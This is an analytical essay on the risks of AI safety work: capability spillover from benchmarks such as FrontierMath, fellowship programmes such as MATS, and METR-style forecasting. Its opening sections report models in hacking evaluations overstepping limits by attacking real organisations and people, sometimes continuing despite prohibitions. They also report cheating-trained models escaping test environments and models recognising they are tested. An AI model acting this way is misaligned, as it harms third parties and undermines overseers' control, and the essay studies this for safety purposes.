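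Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and accessed restricted data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

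Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company should still expect about four break-ins in 100,000 runs. AISI's rate was one in 12, but AISI counted all unsanctioned actions and had deliberately given the models internet access.

### Did testing create the danger or reveal it?

On one reading, the testers created a danger that would not otherwise have arisen at that time. They removed the filters and told the models to attack. Some of AISI's tasks came with the wrong instructions, which made the tasks look impossible to solve in the intended way, and AISI had not told the models to leave real people alone. The security expert Bruce Schneier read AISI's published prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models had found loopholes in the rules but had not broken them.

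Anthropic's own evidence partly supports this reading. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that hacking tests reward persistence and working around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Anthropic also found that the filters on Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked the company's three main incidents.

On the other reading, testing revealed a tendency that would have appeared in ordinary use. Some of AISI's models overstepped even when they had the correct instructions, and Anthropic's October cases came from internal use as well as from tests. People other than testers also have unfiltered models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that the organisations Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 get it without the filters built into Fable 5. AISI (2026) considers the behaviour important beyond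 testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

Supporters of this second reading sometimes add that it is better for a model to misbehave while testers are watching, but hardly anyone was watching in these cases. Anthropic found one of its incidents about seven months after it happened, and the two affected organisations it first managed to reach had not noticed anything.

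Neither reading requires the models to have had plans of their own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that both companies' models seemed to stay focused on completing their assigned tests. The dispute is about how far a model will go to finish a task, and whether it would go as far outside a test.

### Evidence that could separate the two readings

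Anthropic and AISI have both replayed parts of the incidents in simulation, varying what the model was told. In Anthropic's replays, Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system about 69 percent of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (67 percent). A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23 percent, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero, so the missing instruction explains much of this model's behavior.

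The belief that a target is part of the test explains less of Mythos 5's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's summary of its earlier work to indicate that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said the attack would harm real people.

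In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had revised that view, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

Training is one possible source of this tendency. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could complete by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic has not found a single root cause of the real incidents, but it suspects that similar flaws in its ordinary training contributed, which would mean the tendency existed before anyone tested for it.

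A weakness of all these experiments is that a model may attack because it has correctly recognised that it is in a simulation, where nobody gets hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Better evidence would come from real work outside hacking tests. Organisations that use unfiltered Mythos 5 are a useful comparison because their models also lack filters but presumably get fewer impossible tasks. If these organisations had serious incidents about as often as the testers did, test design would not be the main cause, but if they had almost none, it probably would be. To be 95 percent confident that the rate in ordinary use was below one in 23,500 sessions, someone would have to check about 70,000 sessions and find no incidents.

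For now, a mixture of the two readings fits the evidence best. The milder October cases suggest that models also overstep limits in ordinary work. In the serious attacks, the tendency probably came from training, while the test conditions explain why it appeared when it did and who was affected.

### Safer tests may reveal less

The accidents are a failure of implementation robustness, since hardly anyone objects to learning what models can do. They are a reason to test more carefully before they are a reason to test less. Anthropic now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to follow these rules when they run hacking tests with reduced filters:

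- seal the environment off from the internet by default, and check the seal before every evaluation;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
- state what is off limits as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as a claim about the environment;
- monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But OpenAI's environment was supposed to be isolated, so isolation has to be backed up by monitoring.

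These rules make tests less informative. Real attackers have the internet, so a model that fails in a sealed environment might succeed for a criminal. Including a clear prohibition also prevents testers from seeing how the model behaves when a busy customer forgets to include one. That is a serious loss, because Anthropic's ordinary checks before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. Testers can offer a simulated internet instead, but the model may recognise the simulation.

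The known harm so far is small compared with the value of finding this out before such models are in wide use. That could change, because better models would succeed at some of the things Mythos 5 tried and failed to do, and the harm from a single success could outweigh the value of many tests.

### How tests can help developers

Capability spillover is progress in AI capabilities caused by work meant to improve safety. Evaluation can cause it in three main ways.

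A hard benchmark can become a target even if no one trains a model on its questions. Researchers improve fastest at things they can measure, and difficult problems with checkable answers let them see which of two training methods works better. The benchmark also gives rival teams a score to compete over.

Methods for drawing out a model's best performance can end up in products. The better tools that helped GPT-4 Turbo exploit many more software flaws would be just as useful to a company selling a security product. An automatically scored test can also become a training task, which the model attempts thousands of times while training reinforces whatever scores well. If the scoring has loopholes, the model may also learn to cheat. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in the spring, it found problems in more than 10 percent of them, including broken tasks and tasks that models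 could cheat on.

High scores also help companies attract customers and investors, whose money funds the next model. The scores are more convincing when the evaluator has a reputation for independence.

### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about such harms concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI published in November 2024. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and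 that Epoch was holding some back to check the results.

The episode also shows how a score can work as marketing. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it. The two results came from different versions and test conditions, so the lower score does not show that the first was false, but customers could not buy the model that had made headlines.

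Epoch added a harder tier in July 2025, and the best score on it was about 5 percent. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of that tier.

This rise does not show that FrontierMath caused the progress. Epoch chose problems that almost no model could solve, so scores had little room to fall. More computing power and better training methods would have raised scores even if OpenAI had never seen the problems.

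If OpenAI had trained on the benchmark problems it held, its models should do better on those than on equally hard ones that Epoch kept back. If the benchmark only led OpenAI to put more effort into research mathematics, its models would improve on both sets, so comparing the sets would not reveal the effect. Detecting it would require checking whether OpenAI's models gained more in mathematics, relative to other skills, than the models of rivals without access. Even a larger gain would not prove that the benchmark caused it, since OpenAI may have paid for the benchmark because it already planned to improve at mathematics.

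### Can evaluators limit the spillover?

Private test sets are the most common safeguard. They protect the measurement well, since a model cannot memorise answers that its developer has never seen. They do less to prevent spillover, because a company can aim for a high score without seeing the questions. An evaluator could also limit how often a company may submit a model, so that the company cannot use the test to choose between training methods.

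Testers who find a dangerous skill can tell the developer and the government immediately but delay publishing the technique that revealed it until others have caught up. Outside researchers cannot check the result in the meantime. The delay also does not help if the testers share the technique with the developer, which is the organisation best placed to build it into a product.

Defenders of evaluation also argue that safety groups do only a small share of benchmark work. AI companies, universities and firms that sell training tasks do most of it, and a company that wants a new benchmark can commission one, as OpenAI did. Suppose, for illustration, that benchmarks account for a tenth of the pace of AI progress and that safety groups do a twentieth of the benchmark work. Safety groups would then speed up AI progress by half a percent, or about two days a year.

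Some campaigners would still object to those two days because they think test results no longer persuade legislators. But researchers and companies also use the results, for example to judge when AI can take over part of safety research. The small-share argument is weaker when nobody else is measuring a skill, because a safety group may then be creating the only target.

Much therefore depends on which skill a benchmark measures. A benchmark for automated AI research gives companies a target in an area where many people in AI safety particularly fear rapid progress. Testing whether models stay within set limits encourages companies to make improvements worth having, and Anthropic has added such tests to its pre-release checks. Scores on these tests may still improve for the wrong reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the AISI replays that Järviniemi and colleagues analysed, but they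 suspect the improvement came partly from the model recognising that someone might be testing its alignment.

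## Training and funding more AI safety researchers

People who learn to make AI safer also learn skills that AI companies will pay for, so field-building can cause capability spillover, just as evaluations can. Supporters reply that every other intervention needs skilled people. Critics answer that the field has already supplied staff, and even founders, to the companies that safety researchers worry about.

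### From a first course to a job

Many people start with a short course. BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups at Cambridge University, had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and has now trained more than 10,000 people. Such courses are cheap, and an early one cost £440 per student.

The next step is often a fellowship, a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. The largest is MATS, which runs for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. It received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. Each additional fellow costs $40,800, according to Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the programme. Policy fellowships also attract many applicants. More than 3,700 people applied for one run by the Federation of American Scientists, according to its announcement, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

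Grants let people continue their research or start organisations. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a 2023 grant of $143,000 that launched Timaeus, a research group led by a MATS alumnus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund presents this as proof that its approach works, but it chose the example because the grant had succeeded. The people behind the 2023 grant included Kidd and the alumnus's former MATS mentor, so some people who train newcomers also help decide who gets funded.

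A shortage of jobs is now the main obstacle for people entering the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said they had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they mostly hire people who need little supervision. They also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

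### Where the alumni go

By August 2026, more than 527 people had been through MATS. MATS says 80 percent of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Kidd says 10 percent of those who finished before 2025 have founded an organisation or a team.

The surveys behind such figures are voluntary. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) is based on replies from 72 people, or 46 percent of the alumni of the first four programmes, and 78 percent of them said they were working on alignment or control. The share among all these alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of those who did not reply do such work, to 90 percent, if all of them do. MATS got 123 replies to another survey in 2025 and warns that they are skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

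Few MATS alumni report working on capabilities. Three of the 72 alumni in the 2024 survey chose that description, though one described a job that included alignment. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd puts the share at about 2 percent of all alumni and says that another 22 percent do safety work at for-profit companies. The true share in capabilities may be higher, since people who left safety work have less reason to answer a MATS survey.

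### The break-even share

Whether a training programme does net good depends on four quantities:

- *a*, the share of trainees who would have ended up in the same work anyway;
- *s*, the share who do safety work;
- *c*, the share who end up advancing capabilities;
- *r*, the harm one capabilities worker does, divided by the good one safety worker does.

For *N* trainees, the net effect, measured in safety workers, is

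*N* × (1 − *a*) × (*s* − *c* × *r*).

Suppose a programme trains 100 people, half of whom would have done the same work without it. With Kidd's figures of 80 percent in safety and 2 percent in capabilities, and a guess of 5 for *r*, the programme is worth 100 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 35 additional safety workers. At $40,800 per fellow, each additional safety worker costs about $117,000.

The net effect is zero when *c* × *r* equals *s*. If 82 percent of trainees work in one area or the other, this happens when *c* is 82 percent divided by 1 + *r*.

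| Harm of one capabilities worker, relative to the good of one safety worker | Share in capabilities at which the programme breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 7.5% |
| 40 | 2% |

On Kidd's figures, the programme does harm only if a capabilities worker does more than 40 times as much harm as a safety worker does good. But some critics think safety work at AI companies mainly helps those companies sell their models. If the 22 percent count as capabilities workers, *s* is 58 percent, *c* is 24 percent, and the programme does harm whenever *r* is above 2.4. At an *r* of 5, the 100 trainees are worth minus 31 safety workers. Much of the disagreement about technical field-building is about how to classify these people.

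If the share of trainees who would have done the same work anyway is equal in both groups, it changes the size of the effect but not its sign. But the shares may differ. Suppose 90 percent of the safety workers would have entered the field anyway, but none of the capabilities workers would have worked in AI without the programme. The programme then adds eight safety workers and two capabilities workers, and breaks even at an *r* of 4 instead of 40. On the other hand, a trainee who does safety work but would otherwise have worked on capabilities counts twice, for the harm avoided and for the safety work.

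There is little evidence about what would have happened without these programmes. In *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, 19 participants in a part-time course estimated, on average, that they had a 42 percent chance of finishing the same curriculum alone. Those guesses about studying tell us little about careers. Organisers could learn more by choosing among applicants near the cut-off by lottery, then following both those admitted and those turned away. They still wouldn't know whether an employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good, and none of the programmes examined in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* has published anything on that.

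Nobody has measured *r* either, but headcounts suggest that it could be small. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces LinkedIn figures that put the combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at about 26,000 in July 2026. About 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025. If a fifth of the companies' staff do research, adding one person to the safety workforce increases it by a proportion about nine times as large as adding one person to the capabilities workforce does. *r* could therefore be well above 1 only if capabilities progress is far more harmful than equal progress in safety is helpful, or if the people who switch are unusually productive.

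### Safety staff at AI companies

One commenter on Kidd's post asked why scarce charitable money should pay to recruit and train people for extremely rich companies. Those companies do some of the training themselves. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that Anthropic has offered full-time jobs to 25 to 50 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, as well as in safety and security.

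Training can also have unintended effects. Another commenter helped MIRI, a research institute, recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's most obvious success was a participant who seemed uninterested at first but decided during their conversations to work on AI safety. A few months later, this person left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

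Defenders reply that the companies would hire capable people regardless. Even if all the MATS alumni at for-profit companies worked for the three largest AI developers, they would be about 116 people among 26,000. But this reply also weakens the case for field-building, because a company that can easily replace a capabilities researcher can probably replace a safety researcher too. The programme's benefit would then shrink along with its harm. The reply supports field-building only if good safety researchers are harder to find than capabilities researchers, which is plausible for people who can lead a project but less so for new graduates.

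A stronger reply is that safety staff can change a company's decisions from the inside. They see unreleased models, and managers may listen to a colleague more than to a campaigner. But Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, argues in the same comments that the companies have pressed many researchers into understating the risks. New recruits may also have little say over products. Companies told MATS that they mainly choose their own engineers for the jobs that put safety methods into products.

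### When recruits become founders

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* states that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not document the claim, although the link is easy to see for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and people who left it over disagreements about safety founded Anthropic. It is much harder to say what would have happened without this activity. Other people might have started similar companies a little later, with less interest in safety.

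A few trainees who go on to found companies could outweigh all the others. Suppose one trainee in 10,000 helps found a company that does as much harm as 5,000 safety workers do good. That averages out to half a safety worker's worth of harm per trainee. If 80 percent of trainees go into safety, this would cancel more than half of the benefit. A survey of a few hundred alumni would probably miss such a rare case.

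Kidd nevertheless wants more founders, and MATS opened a track for them in autumn 2026. Habryka expects many young founders to end up selling training tasks to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, including Mechanize, founded by former forecasters, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. This count is reassuring about the typical founder but doesn't rule out a rare founder with a much larger effect. Another commenter made this point by comparing charities with investors. Investors can lose only the money they invest, so they can sensibly back many risky start-ups in the hope that one succeeds. The harm an AI safety organisation can do has no such limit, so the commenter thought its founders should be more cautious.

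### Growing too fast

Kidd reports that fellowship applications grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold, and wants the field to catch up. Habryka thinks fast growth has already lowered standards. He says the typical MATS fellow has become a weaker contributor over the last few cohorts, and that half of the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence.

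Kidd disputes this. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and mentors' ratings and coding scores have risen. Habryka answers that the acceptance rate would also fall if the programme's prestige attracted people who mainly want prestige, and that such people learn to look like what the selectors want. One fellow who attended the fourth and eighth programmes remembered more outstanding people in the fourth, but also more very weak ones. Kidd and Habryka disagree partly because MATS has become better at finding people who can run machine-learning experiments, while Habryka wants people who ask whether the experiments are worth running.

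Growth can also reduce independence. A commenter pointed out that AI safety charities get their feedback from a few funders, from AI companies, and from a San Francisco Bay Area social scene that those companies dominate. An organisation that wants to grow quickly needs the approval of at least one of these groups. Kidd's remedy is to choose mentors with divergent views and make people declare conflicts of interest. Kidd also expects a larger field to be more diverse, which seems right only if its sources of funding become more diverse too.

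A larger field also attracts more political opposition. People who distrust it can portray its fellowships, grants and policy groups as one coordinated lobby. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, complains that some critics see any call for AI regulation as an attempt to capture regulators or advertise the companies' products. But a larger field also gains allies. Kidd notes that supporters of President Trump, child-safety groups and an AI policy group together defeated a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. Opposition probably endangers a field whose members all share one background more than it endangers a large one.

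### Visible problems and hidden ones

Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that training more researchers could backfire even if all of them do good safety work.

1. Company leaders and officials can understand some safety problems, such as a model that helps people build bioweapons. They are unlikely to release a powerful AI while they can see that such a problem remains.
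2. Other problems are obscure or easy to overlook. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's examples include whether AI is good enough at philosophy to help with safety research. Leaders may release an AI without noticing that these problems remain.
3. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones.

Suppose companies will release a powerful AI as soon as 100 researchers have done 1,000 person-years of work on visible problems, which takes ten years. Another 20 researchers need to do 200 person-years of work on hidden problems, which also takes ten years. If a training programme adds 25 people who all work on visible problems, companies release the AI after eight years, with a fifth of the hidden work undone. If five of the 25 work on hidden problems instead, companies release it after eight years and four months, and the hidden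 work is complete. On these assumptions, field-building does harm only if it directs nearly everyone to the visible problems.

Short fellowships may well encourage shallow work. One MATS mentor looked at a display of fellows' projects and found most of them shallow, since three months is too short for deep research and a fellow's career benefits most from results that others can quickly recognise. The mentor therefore picked fellows who would be happy to spend the whole period thinking. Dai wants people to make hidden problems visible, which is almost as good as solving them because leaders will then wait. Researchers employed by AI companies can do this too.

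Several commenters doubted that leaders would delay a release over visible problems. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release models despite such problems, solving them makes the release safer without making it happen sooner. Dai replies that the original argument then applies to whichever problems actually delay a release. Leaders do sometimes stop for such problems. For example, OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

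According to Dai's summary, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has replied differently, arguing that people may have to solve a visible problem, such as making current models follow instructions, before they can learn enough to tackle a hidden one. This is a good reason to work on some visible problems, but it does not show that the present balance between visible and hidden problems is right.

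### A letter from inside the companies

The July 2026 letter on pacing automated AI development is the best available evidence that people inside AI companies will speak up. It had 1,224 signatures when thezvi wrote about it a day after publication, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. On the first evening, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. They included Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who has mentored MATS fellows, and people whose job is to improve models, such as Geoff Penington of OpenAI. Penington used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder to find.

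The signatures count against the fear that working at an AI company makes people play down the risks. Field-building probably contributed to them, since it put some of the signatories in their jobs and spread the ideas behind the letter. But several other causes would have produced signatures without it.

- A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that it caused alarm inside and outside the companies.
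- Signing was safe for many employees. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed too, and both companies endorsed the letter.
- Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.
- Each company is under pressure to keep up with its rivals and could gain from a rule that slowed all of them.

The request was also mild, since the signatories did not ask any company to slow down. A sceptic could add that they are still helping to build AI, even though they see a real risk of losing control of it.

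The names of most signatories are public, so someone could check how many had taken a safety course or fellowship and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign. Even a large difference would be partly due to worried people being more likely to apply to such programmes. If a company delayed a release because its safety staff objected, before any accident had forced it to, that would be better evidence of influence from inside.

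### Technical, policy and security training

The break-even example describes technical training, where spillover is the main danger because the same skills can make a model safer or more capable. The danger varies within technical work, since someone who learns to train models with reinforcement learning can move to a capabilities team more easily than someone who studies the mathematics of agency.

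Policy training causes little direct spillover, since knowing how Congress works does not help anyone build a better model. The research organisation GovAI trained 74 fellows in 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists the US Senate, the UK's AISI and Google DeepMind among the places its alumni went. The risk is that fellows promote policies that turn out badly, for example by giving too much power to one agency or a few companies. Fellows can also reduce that risk. Under a proposal from the FAS fellowship, federally funded research centres would test models against the NSA's secret criteria, so that the agency would no longer both set the standard and be the only judge of which models meet it.

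People who learn to protect model weights are less likely to speed up AI research than people who learn to train models. Whether their work does good depends on whether better security is beneficial, which is debated.

For all three kinds, the shortage of senior people matters more than the number of beginners. The employers MATS interviewed wanted researchers who could choose good research questions without guidance, and policy staff with direct experience of government. A programme that turned ten experienced engineers or officials into mentors could make room for many of the trained juniors who have no job.

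## Forecasting AI and monitoring its progress

How many mentors AI safety needs, and how soon, depends on how fast AI improves. Four organisations supply much of the public evidence on the pace of AI progress.

- Epoch AI collects data on the computing power that developers use to train models and on the models' test scores. It combines many scores into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Officials can use the data to decide which chips an export control should cover, or how much training a model needs before a law applies to it.
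- METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures how long a task a model can complete. Companies and governments can use the results to judge when models are becoming able to do AI research, and so when to tighten safeguards.
- The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The answers help a funder decide how widely to spread its bets.
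- The AI Futures Project writes scenarios. The best known, *AI 2027* (April 2025), describes in detail how AI might take over AI research during 2027. Planners can check whether their plans would survive such a pace.

Decision-makers have made little use of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues at RAND think this is partly because officials cannot tell from a probability alone what difference a decision would make. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under a different investment policy or a diplomatic agreement.

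### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning or security to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. If a task takes people a time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

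1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *b* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a *b* of 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 33 percent chance of completing a four-hour task.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though models usually finish faster. Success varies by task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them.

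Forecasters care most about how fast the time horizon grows, and the estimated rate depends on the starting date. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. At the end of 2025, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. If growth continued for a year at these rates, the horizon would reach 18, 35 or 87 hours, respectively.

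METR's measurements are least reliable for long tasks. In January 2026, its set of 228 tasks included 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, and it had timed people on only five of those. Understanding AI noted that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more robust than estimates of any one model's horizon. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier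 for models than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing new evaluations of AI, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, although the models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check.

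### How earlier forecasts turned out

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, became known for a 2021 essay forecasting the years to 2026. OpenAI hired him a year later, and he left in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that the essay read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. That accuracy is impressive, but many people made forecasts in 2021, and readers remember the ones that came true.

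*AI 2027* allows a fairer test because its authors made numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. They had predicted that the best model would score 85 percent on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their prediction. They graded their own predictions, but anyone can check the spreadsheet they published.

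Most other forecasters made the opposite error and underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, but AI experts did too. Todd judged company leaders only a little too optimistic because what they expected within six months took six to 18 months, which is generous given that this is up to three times as long.

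Even people who follow the data closely have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

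The longest-range forecasts are harder to check and less stable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for human-level AI in the largest survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier from one edition to the next. Changing only the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Accurate forecasts of next year's test scores also don't guarantee accurate forecasts about 2045.

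### How far apart forecasters are now

In November 2026, METR published the results of 11 weeks of research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

The report substantially changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In its most aggressive August forecast, the project had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to imply a factor of 1.7, and named the report as their biggest reason for expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By "superhuman AI researcher" they mean AI that a company would choose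 over a team of the world's best human researchers.

The factor of 1.7 is roughly the result of attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI in proportional terms (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). But METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. With 1.4, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.3, so a large change of view depends on a number that could easily be wrong.

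In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but worries that some people are overreacting. The Forecasting Research Institute's June release, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives much later dates for a comparable milestone. The survey asked respondents to assume that the milestone would arrive this century.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
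|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Below 50%, but not far below |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Superforecasters, April and May | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
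| AI experts, April and May | The same | Median 2050 |

The gap exists partly because the Institute's survey came before METR's report. Todd's scores also suggest that superforecasters' dates are too late. But some critics think the forecasters who expect fast progress have misread their main evidence.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies. Naam estimated that the leading models of September 1 would have a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. This was 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon at Google (about 9 minutes). Naam acknowledges that ECI may be a poor basis for the extrapolation, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

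Todd and Naam could both be right. Models have improved on tests faster than most people expected, but the tests may still greatly overstate what models can do in messy work. The fast forecasts for 2027 are plausible if AI research is limited mostly by writing and checking code. If it is limited by choosing good questions, the failed evaluation designs in METR's November tests are a bad sign for those forecasts.

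### Trend lines and money

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Critics worry about a sequence like this:

1. A forecaster publishes a trend that has held for years.
2. Investors and managers treat it as a schedule and expect their rivals to keep to it.
3. They pay for the chips and staff needed to keep up.
4. Powerful AI arrives sooner than it otherwise would have.

The chip industry provides a precedent. It came to base its planning on Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling this observation "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

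AI has at least one documented case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used Epoch's estimates of training computation in *Situational Awareness* to argue that human-level AI by 2027 was plausible. He then started a hedge fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Buying shares in chip and power companies can make it cheaper for them to raise money, though it does not itself build data centres. Aschenbrenner had also seen the trend from inside OpenAI, so he may have needed Epoch's numbers more to persuade readers than to form his own view.

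The size of this effect depends on how much extra money published trends attract. If spending on AI doubles every year, a permanent 1 percent increase makes spending reach each level about five days sooner, and a 10 percent increase about seven weeks sooner. The 1 percent increase seems more likely, because a company raising billions can show investors its revenue and unreleased models, which are more persuasive than an outsider's chart.

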